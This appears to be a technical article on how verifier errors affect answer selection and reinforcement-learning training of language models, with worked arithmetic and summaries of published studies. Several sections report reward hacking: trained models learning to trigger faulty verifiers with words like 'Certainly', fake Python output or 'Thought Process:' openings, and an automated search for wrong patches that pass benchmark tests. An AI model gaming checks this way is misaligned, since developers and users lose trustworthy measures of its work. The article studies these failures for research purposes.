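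With unlimited draws, the program averages 43% accuracy over the two questions. Putting the pooled figures into the formula for a single question gives a forecast of 69%. Using each question's own base accuracy, but A's pooled error rates for both, lowers the forecast to 55%. The remaining 12 points of error come from assuming that the verifier is equally reliable on both questions.

Real forecasts can be wrong for the same reason. With 64 candidates per GPQA question, Iyengar found that checking each candidate with nine judge calls instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points. The forecast gain was 10.0 points using pooled judge rates, but 4.6 points when the forecast kept each calibration question's own candidates and judge verdicts.

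On SWE-Bench Verified, letting the error rates vary between issues halved the average forecast error, from 5.4 points to 2.7. But on CodeContests, letting them vary between problems raised the error slightly, from 2.1 points to 2.6. Varying rates require estimating more quantities from the same data, so they may not be worth modeling when the differences are small or there are few samples per question.

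### Errors in coding tests

Benchmark tests for code miss many mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 29%. MBPP has about 3 tests per problem, and its extended version has 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) uses the extended tests to find problems whose original tests are weak. It samples 16 programs per problem from a small Qwen coding model and defines a problem's "leakiness" as the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extended ones. Because leakiness is a share of accepted programs, it is not F and will change with the generator's base accuracy.

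*Checking the Checkers* gives an overall false-positive figure of 15.3% for that study's MBPP tests, but it is unclear whether this is a share of the wrong programs or of the accepted ones. The paper also reports that only about half of the programs behind these apparent false positives were found to be wrong on inspection. Unclear instructions may explain some of the rest. Stroebl and colleagues describe a HumanEval problem on which some programs failed the extended tests because they raised an error where the tests expected an empty list.

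Tests for larger software projects have gaps too. *Checking the Checkers* describes an automated attacker that searched for incorrect patches that pass the tests in SWE-Bench Verified. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures are the share of tasks whose tests a deliberate search can defeat. The share of an ordinary agent's wrong patches that pass could be much lower.

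Adding tests can also create false negatives. In the same study, 62% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

### Errors in checking maths answers

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference rarely accept wrong answers, but they can reject many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports average true-positive rates of 86–93% for rule-based checkers on maths questions, but only 35–58% on general science questions, where answers can take more varied forms. F can also depend on the question. One checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

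If "correct" means that the reasoning must be sound, comparing final answers also produces many false positives. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions that reached the right final answer and look for serious flaws. These included skipped steps and errors in logic, calculation and the use of concepts. Flaws were more common on harder benchmarks, and drawing more candidates did not eliminate them.

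The type of model mattered more than its size. On AIME, a difficult school maths competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with specialised maths training produced a smaller share of flawed solutions than a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

Wang and colleagues call this share the "false positive rate", but its denominator is the number of solutions with the right final answer. To calculate F, they would also have needed to count the solutions with a wrong final answer. They did not test models trained to reason at length, so their figures may not apply to current models. They also could not replace the human readers with a judge model, because GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at finding the flaws.

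## Combining several verdicts on the same answer

A developer can collect several verdicts on the same candidate, from one verifier or from many, and combine them. If the verifiers made unrelated mistakes, this would be an inexpensive way to build a very good verifier out of mediocre ones. In practice they are often wrong about the same answers, so the gain tends to be much smaller.

### Voting rules on the ROC plot

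Suppose a program calls verifier A three times on each candidate, and A's errors on the three calls are independent. A correct candidate wins a majority vote with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and a wrong one with probability 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028. If the program requires acceptance on all three calls, these probabilities fall to 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.1³ = 0.001.

| Rule | T | F | Youden's index | Precision for our generator | Draws per accepted answer |
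|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 69% | 3.8 |
| At least one of three accepts | 0.999 | 0.271 | 0.728 | 48% | 2.4 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.944 | 90% | 4.6 |
| All three accept | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.728 | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The number of acceptances is a score from 0 to 3, and each rule for combining the three calls is a threshold on that score. Voting therefore gives a yes-or-no verifier an ROC curve. The majority vote has lower error rates of both kinds than a single call. Requiring unanimous acceptance is a stricter threshold, so it moves the point down and to the left.

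The majority vote has a much higher J than unanimity, but unanimity has higher precision. About one in 180 of the answers accepted unanimously is wrong, compared with one in 10 of those accepted by majority vote. J is also the same for the most lenient rule and the strictest one, although their precisions are 48% and 99.5%.

Requiring a unanimous verdict takes more candidates than a majority vote but no more verifier calls. With unanimity, a program can stop checking a candidate at the first rejection, so it averages 9.8 calls per accepted answer, compared with 10.1 for a majority vote that stops once two calls agree.

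### Why verifiers repeat each other's mistakes

All of this assumes that the verdicts are independent. Those from a fixed test suite are not, because it gives the same verdict on an answer every time. If the tests for a median function use only lists of odd length, three runs will all accept a function that is wrong only for even lengths. A judge's verdicts can vary between calls, but a judge that accepts a plausible wrong answer once will often accept it again.

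A wrong answer that fools one judge also tends to fool others. If two judges work out the answer themselves and make the same mistake, both will accept a candidate that contains it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

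Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of φ, then k judges are worth about

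k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

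People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the correlation was just as high, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is less open to dispute. The panel scored 92.7% there, while its best member alone scored 95.5%, though a developer needs labelled data to identify that member.

### When more votes help

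Iyengar models repeated verdicts by giving each candidate its own probability q of acceptance on a single call. T is the average q of the correct candidates, and F is the average q of the wrong ones. Under a majority vote, adding more votes makes acceptance more likely for candidates with q above 0.5 and less likely for those with q below 0.5.

The effect of voting on F therefore depends on how the false acceptances are distributed. Verifier A accepts 10% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has a 10% chance of acceptance on each call, voting removes most of the false acceptances. If A always accepts the same tenth of wrong answers and never accepts the rest, voting leaves F unchanged. Voting can also raise F. Suppose one eighth of wrong answers each have an 80% chance of acceptance, and A never accepts the others. A majority of three then raises F to 11.2%, and a very large number of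 votes raises it to 12.5%. If A also accepts the same 90% of correct answers every time, its precision falls from 69% with one call to 67% with three, and to 64% with a very large number.

Iyengar derives the exact condition for this kind of harm. Write T₁ and F₁ for the rates with one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ for the rates with a majority of k calls. The extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

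Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

Voting does harm when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. This condition depends only on T/F, not on the generator's base accuracy.

Combining votes can raise the ceiling even when it raises F. In one of Iyengar's examples, taking many votes raises F from 47% to 60% but also raises T from 60% to 100%. For a generator that is right 40% of the time, this raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

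A rise in J does not guarantee improvement either. If many votes raised T from 50% to 90% and F from 10% to 20%, J would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, but our generator's precision would fall from 56% to 53%. A developer who can draw only a few candidates might still prefer the higher T, because precision is a ceiling on accuracy that takes many candidates to approach.

### Eight judges on two benchmarks

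Iyengar checked the condition on public data in which eight language-model judges had marked 100 answers to each question, all by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each simulated call went to a randomly chosen judge.

| Nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for false acceptances | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Factor for true acceptances | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | 72%, unchanged | 57% to 64% |
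| Accuracy gained with 4, 16 and 64 candidates | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points | 1.2, 3.3 and 4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the acceptance rate rose from 0.507 to 0.534 for wrong answers and from 0.931 to 0.955 for correct ones. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting made them more likely to pass. Because these pooled rates mix easy and hard questions, Iyengar also applied the condition to each question separately. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 questions but raised it on 86% of GPQA questions.

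Even on GPQA, making nine judge calls was a poor use of a fixed budget. When a judge call used as much of the budget as a new candidate, always making nine calls left accuracy 3.8 points below the best plan, and always making one left it 2.6 points below. On MATH-500, the gaps were 1.7 points for nine calls and 0.1 points for one.

The eight judges were old. Iyengar does not name them, but the data came from a 2025 project whose judges were open models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX, most of them from 2024. A current judge would probably accept far fewer than half of the wrong MATH-500 answers. But results from Kohli's somewhat newer panel suggest that current judges might still share their remaining mistakes.

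### Letting a few rejections decide

Majority voting is particularly weak when judges are lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that judges accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. They propose a "minority veto", which rejects an output if a few judges reject it, even when most accept it.

For example, suppose a judge passes a particular flawed proof 80% of the time. A majority of seven calls would pass it 97% of the time, but all seven would pass it only 21% of the time. If the judge passes a sound proof 98% of the time, all seven calls would pass it 87% of the time.

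In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reject a proof if any check finds an error. They tested this rule on human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Majority voting barely changed the results, but the stricter rule kept improving them as they added checks. Their best version examines the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, which takes up to seven checks. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, T fell from 92% to 86%, but the reported scores imply that F fell from about 32% to 16%. The likelihood ratio rose from 2.8 to 5.4, and J from 0.60 to 0.70. Checking different parts of the proof may also have made the judge's errors less alike than repeating the same check seven times would have.

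Some of the drop in T came from mistakes in the human grades. The researchers read 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected, and found critical errors in 10 of them. But of 20 such rejections by a weaker judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were groundless. A veto works well only if the judges rarely report errors that aren't there, and it cannot stop a wrong answer that every judge always accepts.

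### Weighting verifiers by their reliability

The voting rules above count every verdict equally, even if some verifiers are much more reliable than others. Suppose A and B are separate verifiers with independent errors. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by T/F, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − T)/(1 − F). If A accepts an answer from our generator and B rejects it, the odds that it is right are 0.25 × 9 × 0.505 = 1.14, or a 53% chance. The chance is 58% if B accepts it and A rejects it, and 99% if both accept it.

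Learning these weights directly takes many labelled answers. Weaver, the combined score from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), relies mostly on how often verifiers agree. It assumes that their errors are independent, so two verifiers should both accept a candidate with probability πT₁T₂ + (1 − π)F₁F₂. Weaver measures this rate for every pair, along with each verifier's own acceptance rate, and estimates π from labels on about 1% of the questions. It then searches for the values of T and F that best fit these measurements.

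Agreement is informative because, under this assumption, two verifiers accept the same candidate more often than chance by exactly π(1 − π)J₁J₂. A and B would both accept 9.1% of our generator's candidates, compared with 2.8% if their verdicts were unrelated. With at least three verifiers, most of them better than chance, we can calculate each one's J from the pairwise figures.

But verifiers that share mistakes also agree with each other, and the method then overestimates their reliability. Weaver therefore needs a diverse set of verifiers, as *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) points out. Kohli tried an older label-free method, Dawid–Skene, on the panel of nine judges. On the main dataset it scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote at 72.0%.

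Weaver also drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, which raised average accuracy from 79% to 85% in one test. With 33 open judges and reward models choosing among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. The first answer was correct 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. At least one of the 100 was correct 91.9% of the time, so Weaver came close to the maximum. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept about 98% of its accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by more than 99.9%.

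Most of Weaver's improvement seems to come from using many different verifiers, and the weighting may contribute only a small part. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared Weaver with a simple average of ten highly ranked reward models, which scored 69.1%. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of the larger collection of verifiers on the same data and got about 82%, compared with 86% for Weaver.

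The results on GPQA are also hard to reconcile. Iyengar found that Weaver's top-scored answer was correct 43% of the time, which is worse than selection with one judge call per candidate and no better than picking an answer at random. Lee and colleagues got 66% from Weaver. The difference might arise because Iyengar used ready-made scores from the public data, whereas Lee and colleagues appear to have refitted Weaver. A developer should test a combined score on the intended task before relying on it.

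### Weighting without any labels

FUSE, by Lee and colleagues, is a successor to Weaver that needs no labels. It uses agreement among groups of three verifiers as well as pairs. If errors are independent, the three-way covariance of the verdicts divided by the covariance of two of them depends only on the third verifier. FUSE sets each verifier's threshold to keep this ratio as constant as possible across pairs, which brings the independence assumption closer to true. It then estimates T and F and uses them to choose the weights. It can do this separately for each question, so a verifier can get more weight on the questions where it is more reliable.

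On the Llama 70B data, FUSE matched Weaver, even though Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions. Lee and colleagues then used 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, with 50 answers to each from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They left out questions that the model never answered correctly.

| Way of choosing among 50 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.1% |
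| Plain average of seven verifiers | 51.4% |
| Weaver | 51.2% |
| Best single verifier (GPT-5.2) | 53.5% |
| FUSE | 54.3% |

FUSE beat GPT-5.2 alone by about five questions, while both the plain average and Weaver did slightly worse than choosing at random. On 123 olympiad problems, by contrast, combining verifiers raised accuracy from 53.3% to 63.8%, while the best single verifier reached 59.7%. A plain average did as well as FUSE there because the nine verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent.

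## Youden's index when the verifier supplies the training reward

In the earlier sections, the verifier only chose among a fixed generator's answers, but developers also use its verdicts to train the generator. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the generator answers a question several times, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

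*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. It calculates an answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If the verifier accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

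### The advantage of a correct answer

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked what verifier errors do to this process. Their central result needs only quantities we already have. In a large group, the average reward is the acceptance rate s, and the standard deviation σ is √(s(1 − s)). Correct answers earn T on average, so their expected advantage is (T − s)/σ. For wrong answers it is (F − s)/σ. The difference is

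(T − F)/σ = J/σ.

For our generator, this gap is 1.82 with verifier A, 1.58 with verifier B and 2.5 with a perfect verifier. A therefore provides 73% of the perfect verifier's signal and B 63%. These percentages are the correlations between "correct" and "accepted" from the analysis of selection as moving probability. A is better for training at this point, although B's accepted answers are more accurate.

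Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, correct answers have the higher advantage and accuracy rises. If J is zero, accuracy drifts at random. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, and accuracy falls.

### Speed and outcome

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into a law of motion for the accuracy π on a single question. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, π changes at a rate proportional to

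(J/σ) × [π(1 − π)]².

One factor of π(1 − π) comes from the model learning by comparing correct answers with wrong ones, since it gets few comparisons when either kind is rare. The other comes from the fact that the same adjustment to the model's internal scores moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. If the model never produces a correct answer, training cannot raise π above zero.

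When J is positive, the expression is positive for every π between 0 and 1, so accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, whatever the individual error rates are. This is the argument behind the paper's slogan "rate, not fate", which means that verifier errors slow training but do not change where it ends.

Equation 9 in the January 2026 version contains an error. It gives the speed of training with a noisy verifier, relative to training with a perfect one, as proportional to 1/J, which would mean that models train faster with worse verifiers. Under the paper's own law of motion, speed rises with J, and training time is roughly proportional to 1/J. The paper's example, in which a J of 0.5 requires about twice as much computation, is consistent with the law of motion.

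### The coding experiments

Rad and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested the theory on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems with unit tests and randomly flipped the tests' verdicts at rates they chose. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. The table shows how often the model's first attempt solved a held-out problem, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model's first attempt succeeded 12.8% of the time.

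| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's index | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. The claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged rests on the theory, not the experiments, because accuracy was still rising when the runs with a positive J ended. The researchers say they are agnostic about where it would have settled.

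The drop to 0.2% is also surprisingly large for a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer and longer answers. The training software gave zero reward to any answer that ran over the length limit, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the last stage of training, but their formulas imply an advantage for the verifier with the false positives. The remaining error eventually shrinks as 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/t if there are some.

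The start of training offers a better explanation. When accuracy is 12.8%, the verifier with no false positives accepts 4% of answers, so σ is 0.19. The verifier with no false negatives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44. The gap J/σ is therefore 2.3 times as large for the first verifier. In groups of eight, many of which would contain no accepted answer, that ratio falls to about 1.2. Above 50% accuracy the order reverses, so for a given J, false negatives do less harm than false positives on hard questions and more harm on easy ones.

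### Random errors and fixed errors

Rad and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many developers include one, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, to stop the model from losing its other abilities. With such a penalty, accuracy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty, so noise lowers the final accuracy by weakening the reward signal. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, for the same penalty, the final accuracy is strictly lower with noisy rewards than with clean ones.

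The size of the loss is easiest to calculate for Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. In the best model, the probability of each answer is its starting probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where r is the answer's expected reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the verifier errs at random, r is T for every correct answer and F for every wrong one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of being right by e^(J/λ), so verifiers can be ranked by J alone.

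But a test suite gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same program, so an answer's expected reward is exactly 1 or 0. Training therefore raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, whether the answer is right or wrong. As λ approaches zero, the probability of a rejected answer also approaches zero, and the accepted answers keep their original proportions. Rejection sampling, which Dorner and colleagues analysed for selection, produces the same distribution. In this limit, the trained model's accuracy equals the verifier's precision on the starting model's answers.

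| Penalty weight (λ) | Perfect verifier | A, random errors | B, random errors | A, fixed errors | B, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 55% | 40% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 86% | 64% | 66% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 69% | 93% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 93% |

If errors are random, training with A produces the better model unless the penalty is so weak that both verifiers lead to near-perfect accuracy. If errors are fixed, training with B produces the better model once the penalty is fairly weak, for the same reason that B is better for selection. *Checking the Checkers* lists an unresolved disagreement over whether developers should choose verifiers for high precision or for high J. Part of the answer may be that the two recommendations suit different kinds of error.

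Without a penalty, every mixture of accepted answers receives the maximum reward, so the result of training depends on which accepted answers the model learns first.

### An illustration: one wrong pattern that always passes

Rad and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. The following invented case shows what can happen when it does not.

Suppose verifier A supplies the reward for training our generator, and 1% of the generator's answers share a faulty pattern that A always accepts. A accepts 8.9% of the other wrong answers, so its overall F is still 10%. It accepts 90% of correct answers, so J is 0.80 as before.

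To follow training, we use the version of the dynamics that Rad and colleagues derive by adding a KL penalty to each update. The penalty limits how far an update can move the model from its previous state, but does not tie it to the starting model. These dynamics follow the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, in which each kind of answer grows at a rate equal to its advantage. After u units of training, the share of each kind is proportional to its starting share times e^(au), where a is its acceptance rate.

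| Training (u) | Correct | Faulty pattern | Other wrong answers | Current J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 87% | 7% | 6% | 0.31 |
| 7 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0% | −0.09 |
| 20 | 73% | 27% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 12% | 88% | 0% | −0.10 |

Training first removes the wrong answers that A usually rejects. Most of the remaining wrong answers are ones that A always accepts, so F climbs from 10% towards 100%. Accuracy peaks when J reaches zero and then declines. The always-accepted wrong answers eventually replace the right ones, because A accepts right answers only 90% of the time. The rule about the sign of J holds at every moment, and Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may change during training. But a developer who measured J only at the start would see 0.80 and expect steady improvement.

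A lasting penalty for moving away from the starting model would help here. Under Dr. GRPO, a penalty of weight λ holds the model at the row where u = 1/λ. A λ of about 0.14 would keep accuracy near its peak of 90%, while a much smaller λ would let the faulty pattern take over.

In plain GRPO, without the penalty on each update, the model adjusts its score for a kind of answer only when it samples that kind, so the change in the score is proportional to the kind's current share as well as its advantage. If the correct answers count as one kind, the first change in their score is about 17 times as large as the change in the faulty pattern's, even though the pattern has the higher advantage. The pattern therefore becomes rarer relative to the correct answers at first, and it may stay negligible throughout any realistic run. With only a few samples per question, the model might never produce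 it. This protection is weaker if the same trick works on every question, because the model can then learn it from any question.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran controlled experiments on such errors. Their models added and subtracted long decimal numbers, a task on which the researchers could check every answer exactly. They then built faulty verifiers and trained a model with each. Qwen3-1.7B-Base started at 21% accuracy and reached the following levels:

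| Verifier used in training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

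The two random verifiers have a J of only 0.5, yet they lowered the model's score by at most 3.4 points. The last three lowered it far more because the model could learn to trigger their errors. With "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Nearly every answer earned the reward, so the reward could do little to improve the model. With "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output instead of writing the working that had led to right answers.

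A trigger's initial frequency mattered too. In 51 further runs, each with a different three-word trigger, the researchers compared how often the trigger initially appeared and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Answers containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were somewhat less accurate than average, by similar amounts. The first trigger appeared in 12.8% of initial answers, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and the model still reached 89% accuracy. We would expect this if plain GRPO reinforces rare patterns only weakly.

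The trigger's acceptance rate also affected training as the illustration suggests. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, it accepted correct answers more often. The Qwen run began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger.

The initial J was misleading in two of the experiments. In one, the researchers changed the verifier that accepts near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial F and so raised J, but the models ended up less accurate. In the other, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. J was close to zero at the start, yet Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

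### Training with naturally faulty verifiers

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) tested the gaps that already exist in the MBPP coding tests, whereas Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately. The experiment was *preregistered*, meaning that the researcher committed to the main comparisons before collecting the data. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs rewarded by MBPP's original tests and five by the extended tests.

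The weak original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but hardly affected what the model learned. On 292 held-out problems, models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points less accurate than those trained on the extended tests. The 90% interval for this difference runs from 0.42 points more accurate to 0.74 points less accurate, within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points.

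As noted earlier, about half of the programs that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones are really wrong, so the original tests rewarded bad code. But the share of such programs among those rewarded did not grow during training. Samples from the untrained models contained the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the models to look for gaps in the tests. The share did not grow in twelve longer runs either. These runs trained two other small models for 800 steps, and half of the runs used the original tests. However, a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in one model's data.

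This is the best evidence that verifiers with positive J and natural errors can be harmless, but it comes from small models and short runs. Training raised accuracy on held-out MBPP problems by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, which left little room for a large difference between the two rewards. A stronger model trained for longer would have more chances to find a flaw in the verifier, and exploiting it could reduce the model's accuracy by more.

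False negatives in natural verifiers do modest but measurable harm to training. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, describes TinyV, a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues for maths training. A rule-based checker marks each answer first, and a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters reviews only the answers that the checker rejects. Restoring reward to wrongly rejected answers raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5 and made each training step take about 6% longer. Without this correction, the model learned more slowly at first and also had a lower score at the end of the fixed training run. Xu and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

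Judges can fail much more severely. The same synthesis reports that Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to accept generic openings, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues used a judge that accepts or rejects, and five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 steps.

### Results that Youden's index does not predict

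Some results conflict with the theory even though the errors were random. *Checking the Checkers* summarises work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. A J of 0.2 therefore lowered its score by less than four points. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

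Improvement on one familiar benchmark does not prove that a verifier's J is positive, because training can raise a model's score even when J is zero. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possibility is contamination. The Qwen model may have seen MATH-500 problems in earlier training, since it can complete many of them from their first 60%. Another is that clipping, a step in the algorithm that limits the size of each update, reinforces habits the model already has.

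Wrong reference answers are another problem. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes, so the verifier rewarded answers the model already tended to give. The average score on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. An average F over all questions would understate this problem, because on each affected question the verifier always accepts the wrong answer the model is most likely to give.

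### Correcting the reward with estimated error rates

If a developer knows T and F, simple arithmetic can remove the bias from random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with

(r − F) / J.

With verifier A, an accepted answer then earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. Correct answers earn 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and wrong answers earn 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. The signal is noisier, though, because a small J makes every individual reward larger in magnitude.

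In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies the update by 1/J, which restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. In ordinary GRPO, the correction has no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. For GRPO, the researchers therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would be without verifier errors and divide by that instead.

They tested the method first with artificial noise and then with real reward models. To measure T and F for the reward models, they set aside 20% of the training questions and altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong. Every row of the table except the last uses Dr. GRPO.

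| Model, task and source of error | Youden's index | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K, artificial noise | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K, artificial noise | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS coding problems, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reward model, GRPO | 0.46 | 76.5% | 79.1% |

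The corrected runs did better in every comparison, but some of the gains may be due to chance. In the setting of the last row, the researchers also tried GRPO with the simple correction alone, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. That correction has no effect on GRPO according to their algebra, so the drop was probably ordinary variation between runs. Several of the reported gains are smaller than this 3.7-point drop. With light artificial noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with perfect rewards, which suggests that the correction sometimes helps for reasons unrelated to verifier errors.

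*Checking the Checkers* also covers a version by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small second verifier. With real checkers, their version added 1.2 to 2.8 points. When Zhu and Kang tried the same correction on references that contained the model's own mistakes, it failed even with the true noise rates.

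Corrections of this kind cannot stop a model from exploiting a faulty pattern. They give every accepted answer the same new reward, so an answer that always passes still earns more than one that passes 90% of the time. A trusted verifier can prevent this, even if it is used only occasionally. When Egashira and colleagues used an error-free verifier on every tenth step, the models that had stalled came close to normal performance. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and they prevented the collapse only by using the error-free verifier on every second step.

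## Estimating the error rates from labelled outputs

The calculations so far have taken T and F as known, but a developer has to estimate them from a calibration set. A set of a few hundred outputs often leaves too much uncertainty to tell whether a verifier meets its target.

### From a sample to T, F and J

The developer first draws a random sample of outputs from the generator that the verifier will check, on the kind of questions expected in use. Error rates measured on another generator may not apply, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes. Someone then labels each output as correct or wrong without seeing the verifier's verdict, and the developer counts the outputs in each of the four combinations of label and verdict.

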